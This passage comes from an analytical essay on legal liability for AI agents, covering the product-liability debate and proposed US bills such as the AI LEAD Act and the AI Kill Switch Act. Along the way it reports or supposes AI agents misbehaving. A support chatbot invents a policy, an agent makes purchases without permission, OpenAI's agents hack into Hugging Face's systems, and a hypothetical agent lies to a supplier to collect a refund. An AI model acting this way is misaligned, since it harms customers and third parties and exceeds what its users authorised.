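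Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell set an unfair test, because few studies exist, their data are poor, and hardly any area of law could show its benefits to that standard. They add that aircraft and vaccines, two of the main examples, are unusual products. An aircraft maker has strong reasons to prevent crashes even without lawsuits. In interviews with executives of large companies, published in 1983, researchers found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives were often unsure what the law required them to change.

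Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that markets and regulators depend on lawsuits for information. Customers can't avoid a danger they haven't heard of, and by the time they hear of it, the product may have hurt many people. Finally, Goldberg and Zipursky think people should be able to hold a company accountable for wrongfully injuring them, whatever the effect on accident rates.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply to their critics that they never proposed abolishing liability for every widely sold product. They add that these critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates, and never discuss its legal costs. The complaint about costs is fair. The lack of a study is weaker evidence than they suggest, because so many things affect accident rates that a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

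For agents, the answer probably depends on who gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, because strangers can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. The woman whose kitchen burned didn't choose the agent's provider. The shop that chose it might switch, but may not hear about every fire. Ordinary commercial agents are also regulated more lightly than cars or aircraft, so liability has more to add. Polinsky and Shavell note that their method works equally well for services, so this argument holds whether a court calls an agent a product or a service.

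Their case is more persuasive for customers' own losses. In April 2025, Cursor's customer service chatbot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many customers canceled, and the company apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies, as Haykel describes. Customers got that result without going to court. When OpenAI's Operator agent bought a reporter $31.43 worth of eggs without permission, a refund was a better remedy than a lawsuit.

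Market pressure might not be enough to make providers prevent expensive failures, though. In the version of the example where victims recover 20% of their losses, the stop control costs $2 million and saves the provider about $788,000 a year under strict liability. If customers leave only when the provider fails to stop an episode early, each of these failures would have to cost the provider about $138,000 in lost profit to make up the difference. A provider with many competitors might lose that much, but one whose customers have built their business around its agent probably would not.

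### How far evidence from devices carries over

Medical device makers resemble agent providers in some ways. They sell complicated products whose risks customers struggle to judge, and they depend on suppliers. The supply-chain finding probably carries over best, at least to small agent companies that rely on someone else's model. The scanner study also gives some reason to expect more alerts and limits on agents after a well-publicized accident.

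Companies can change AI agents much faster than medical devices. A device maker usually needs FDA permission before it sells an important new product, whereas an agent's provider can add a spending limit within a day. Safety improvements could therefore come much faster after a lawsuit, and a 40% fall in new products over seven years seems a poor guide to how a software company would respond. But a seven-year lawsuit over an agent would concern a version that the provider had replaced long ago, so its engineers might learn little from the judgment.

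Defective implants injure people, so their makers face a stronger threat of liability than companies whose agents' failures mostly destroy data or waste money. The device studies are therefore more relevant to agents that handle medicines or control machines.

Researchers would also find it harder to measure the effect on agents. The FDA collects reports of device failures, but no comparable US database appears to cover commercial agents. If a provider runs the same version of its agent everywhere, researchers also couldn't measure the EU directive's effect on it by comparing the EU with the United States, which has no equivalent. Any safety improvement would reach both places at once.

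## Proposed laws that would settle the question

Lawmakers could settle the question with one statute, while courts may take years to settle it case by case. Some proposals would classify AI as a product. Others would leave it unclassified and change the standard of liability, the companies that must pay or the losses that victims can recover.

| Proposal | Main change | Status in December 2026 |
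|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Calls AI systems products and lets individuals recover financial losses | Senate bill from September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Gives developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Calls advanced models products and their developers manufacturers | Model bill for states from July 2026 |
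| CLAIM Act | Makes developers liable even if they took reasonable care | House draft from October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Makes developers of advanced models strictly liable for disasters | Model bill for states from July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Senate proposal from fall 2026 |

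None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Neither model bill has force unless a state legislature passes a version of it.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal bill is the *AI LEAD Act*, by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. The definition covers software that makes recommendations as well as software that acts, with no exception for software that runs on its provider's servers. A shop's agent would count as a product whether it relisted a burnt heater itself or only told the owner that the heater was safe to sell.

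A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- It failed to take reasonable care over the design.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

Only the last ground imposes strict liability. Under the first, the claimant must usually identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define this phrase. The Restatement (Third) uses similar words for very dangerous products with little value, such as an exploding cigar, and an agent that does useful work would rarely qualify. The bill does not repeat the alternative-design requirement for the strict liability ground, so claimants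 would probably argue that they can avoid the requirement by suing on that ground. Courts might resist this argument because accepting it would leave the requirement with little effect.

The strict ground also fits hosted agents badly. It depends on the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution, and the bill does not specify whether an overnight update counts as a new distribution. The EU directive addresses this problem by holding manufacturers responsible for as long as they control the product.

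The bill's biggest change may be to the losses people can recover, because its definition of harm includes financial injury. Sebastian Heyneman could at least try to claim for the Davos sponsorship that his agent arranged. PocketOS apparently could not sue, because section 301 gives that right only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, even though the bill's headings mention harm to businesses.

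PocketOS might benefit more from the proposed limits on contract terms. A developer could not enforce a term that waives a deployer's rights, dictates where the deployer must sue or "unreasonably limits liability", and this would also apply to related state-law claims. A $2,400 cap on a $30,000 loss would be an obvious term to challenge. If the cap were struck down, a company with a good contract claim could recover far more than it can now, even without the new federal claim.

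A deployer such as a shop would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. It could also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The woman whose kitchen burned could then collect her $500,000 from the shop, which would have to seek reimbursement from the bankrupt startup. Shops would therefore have a good reason to check a developer's insurance before subscribing.

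A developer could reduce its liability under this bill by adding a stop control. Claimants could no longer propose one as the safer design, and a jury could treat it as evidence of care. It would not be a complete defense, because the strict liability ground applies even to a developer that "exercised all possible care". An agent that causes harm before anyone can stop it might still be defective.

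### Other duty-of-care and product bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn released her draft of the Trump America AI Act on March 18, 2026. The draft is nearly 300 pages long (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). It would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. This would change little for a burnt kitchen, since negligence law already imposes a similar duty. It would matter more where a company denies owing any duty to strangers, as OpenAI has in the Florida State University litigation. A stop control would count in the company's favor, as it does in an ordinary negligence case.

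The draft would override some state AI laws but let states pass more protective ones. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) warns in its alert on the draft that a general exception for other state laws may defeat the aim of a single national rulebook. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that combines a duty of care with power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. The scope of that override could matter more to injured people than the new duty, because most of their claims come from state law.

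The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). The act would cover general-purpose models that could kill or seriously injure people, or disrupt critical infrastructure, if they ran without meaningful human control. It would treat such a model as a product even when its developer delivers it as a service. The developer would be the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially, and routine fine-tuning would not count as substantial.

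This proposal gives stop controls the most weight. A court deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider whether a person could have understood, directed and overruled it in time to prevent the harm. For a model that runs autonomously, the relevant controls include preset limits, continuous monitoring and a way to halt it. The court would also consider how fast the model acts, whether its actions are reversible, and whether staff had real authority to intervene. A control that is impractical to use would not protect the developer. For example, a 48-hour delay on deletions, like the one Railway added, would help the developer's case a lot, but a stop button would help little if the only manager allowed to press it was asleep.

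For at least six years, developers would also have to keep logs, test results and records of who could shut the model down. If the records for the relevant period were missing, the court could draw conclusions against the developer. A developer that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days would face more legal risk than under the EU directive.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Other proposals avoid classifying agents as products by drawing on an older kind of strict liability. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. American courts developed this into a rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, an example from Lawfare.

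Many courts use six factors from the Restatement (Second) to decide whether strict liability applies to an activity: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value outweighs its dangers. The reasonable care factor is often decisive. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that care could have prevented the leak and that negligence law was therefore adequate.

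That reasoning also makes the rule harder to apply to a returns agent, because a simple check would stop most burnt heaters from going back on sale. Even for models that can hack, a court could say better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems. The rule also mainly covers physical harm, whereas Hugging Face lost data and staff time.

It is also hard to decide who carries on the activity. When a blasting crew damages a house, the crew is strictly liable under this rule, but the company that made the dynamite generally is not. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to apply a similar Louisiana doctrine to companies that sold handguns, because the injuries came from what other people did with them. A developer that sells an agent outright could use the same argument to leave the shop with the liability. A provider that hosts the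 agent would find that argument harder to make, because it helps run the agent every day.

Scholars disagree about whether courts should extend strict liability to advanced AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that training and deploying such systems fits the reasons behind the rule, though he concedes that applying it to them would significantly extend existing law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence instead, with qualifications. Existing cases favor Ramakrishnan's approach, at least for ordinary commercial agents, so advocates of strict liability would have a better chance with a legislature than with the courts.

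### Making careful developers pay

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would settle the question for harm caused by agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

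The woman with the burnt kitchen is clearly a third party. Under the drafts, she would no longer need the provider's test results to show that the provider was careless, but she would still have to prove that its agent caused the fire. The drafts would probably help PocketOS less, because it was a customer.

Under a rule like this, a stop control is not a defense, but it still saves the provider money by preventing harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, the savings covered the control's cost when the provider had to compensate every victim in full.

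The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is much narrower. It would classify developing, training and releasing the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, but would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. That means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness in at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run would be liable. The act would exempt independent deployers and users, but they could still be liable under other laws.

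The thresholds can be met gradually, because deaths, injuries and property damage count over any 12 months. Suppose 110,000 shops use agents built on one developer's model, and each shop has a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 fire. The expected total is 2,200 fires and $1.1 billion in damage, which meets the damage threshold. If a stop control prevented a quarter of the fires, the damage would fall to $825 million and the developer would owe nothing under the act. A developer near the threshold would therefore have a strong reason under the act to add such a control, while one far below it would have none. The first families to lose their homes would also have to wait to learn whether the total harm reached a threshold and gave them a claim.

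The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that AI development remains highly risky even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The first argument supports strict liability, but the problem of proof could be addressed by a weaker measure, such as the record-keeping rule in the institute's own product bill or the presumptions in the EU directive.

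### Liability for agents that hack

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, addresses a different gap. Federal hacking law requires intent, which makes it hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley said that agents are "a product" and that their makers should pay when reckless design causes serious damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had already introduced it.

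Accounts of the standard differ too. Roll Call reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower threshold for developers, who would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that overlooked a hole in its test environment might escape liability under the standard Roll Call reports but not under the one 葉 describes.

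Because the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it could also let victims recover more kinds of losses. That statute already lets companies claim the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring data, costs that the economic loss rule may exclude from a negligence claim. Hugging Face would benefit a good deal, but the bill would not help someone whose kitchen burned, because no hacking was involved.

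A stop control would be strong evidence of reasonable safeguards if someone could use it in time. In the attack on Hugging Face, a stop control would not have helped without an earlier alarm.

### Weil's case for changing the law

Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning in October that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Suppose the shop's agent falsely tells a supplier that 40 heaters arrived broken and collects a refund. If a clerk had done this, it would be fraud, and the shop would probably be liable. With an agent, it may be that nobody at the shop or the developer intended to deceive anyone. The supplier could probably get the refund back, but might recover nothing for the days it spent investigating the supposed fault.

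In his article that month, Weil called for changes that would make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers. They are right that some harm would go uncompensated, but negligence and product liability cover more of it than the phrase "no one could be liable" suggests.

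Weil earlier proposed a way to handle disasters too large for any company to pay for. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* explains that he would let courts award punitive damages after a small accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an agent disrupts a city's water treatment and causes $200,000 of damage. Experts estimate that one in 1,000 such failures would poison the supply and cause $20 billion of harm, of which the developer could pay only $2 billion. The court could spread the unpaid $18 billion over 1,000 failures and add $18 million to the award. If a stop control made the disaster ten times less likely, the extra sum would fall to $1.8 million.

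This would reward developers for preventing disasters that have never happened. Ordinary compensation cannot do that once the harm exceeds a company's assets. However, the estimates would be very uncertain, and $18 million is 90 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, although courts may consider harm that nearly occurred.

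### The administration's position

Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who favors existing liability law over new rules, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to Eastland, Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, gave this position some support by saying the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and how far users share responsibility.

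The administration's position also fits poorly with its policy toward the states. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, even though most existing liability law is state law. Leake & Andersson note that the order does not address product liability, and say it is unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act or regard it as a burden on developers.

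### Objections from industry and its allies

The most common objection is that more liability would slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back the technology and the economy. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He has also argued that it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming.

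Weil (2025) replied to Frazier in *The case for AI liability*, warning that blocking state AI laws could remove emerging forms of accountability and leave nothing in their place. Liability also costs a developer relatively little if its agents seldom hurt anyone, whereas a licensing rule costs the same however safe they are. The medical device studies give some support to both sides, since suppliers withdrew from the implant market but later devices failed less often. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would also be fairer, because it would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

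The objection about small firms is stronger against some bills than others. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for small developers, so a two-person company could face the same claims as OpenAI. The institute's catastrophe bill exempts almost everyone except the largest developers. Small businesses are also among the customers who suffer when an agent fails. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether users with little technical expertise should bear all of that risk.

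Open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the hardest problem. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban them, arguing that they strengthen defenses and increase transparency, 葉 reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open models have these benefits. None of the liability proposals here would ban them, but the catastrophe bill would make a developer liable for foreseeable disasters from any copy or modified version for five years after release. The developer could not use a stop control to halt a copy on someone else's computer, so it could reduce its liability only by testing more before release or by keeping the weights private.

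### Immunity, compensation funds and kill switches

Some lawmakers would instead protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act bill would give them conditional protection in return for disclosing how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which reached a state Senate committee in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under either bill, a developer could gain more protection from publishing documents than from building a stop control, unless the required protocol had to include one.

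Haykel describes a third option, a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly. The woman with the burnt kitchen could be paid without a lawsuit. But developers would have little reason to add stop controls unless their contributions to the fund depended on how safe their agents were.

Congress could also require the control directly. In July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to build a way to shut down a model immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. One day's maximum penalty would be ten times the yearly cost of the control in the 1,000-agent example, and it would not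 depend on whether victims can recover their losses.

Shutting off a whole model may be the wrong response to one shop's burnt heaters, because it would cut off every other customer. But requiring a shutdown switch could strengthen liability claims. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates an applicable safety statute would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that statute addresses. If Congress passed both bills, a claimant hurt by a model that its developer could not shut down might no longer have to argue about alternative designs. She would still have to show that shutting it down would have prevented her injury.
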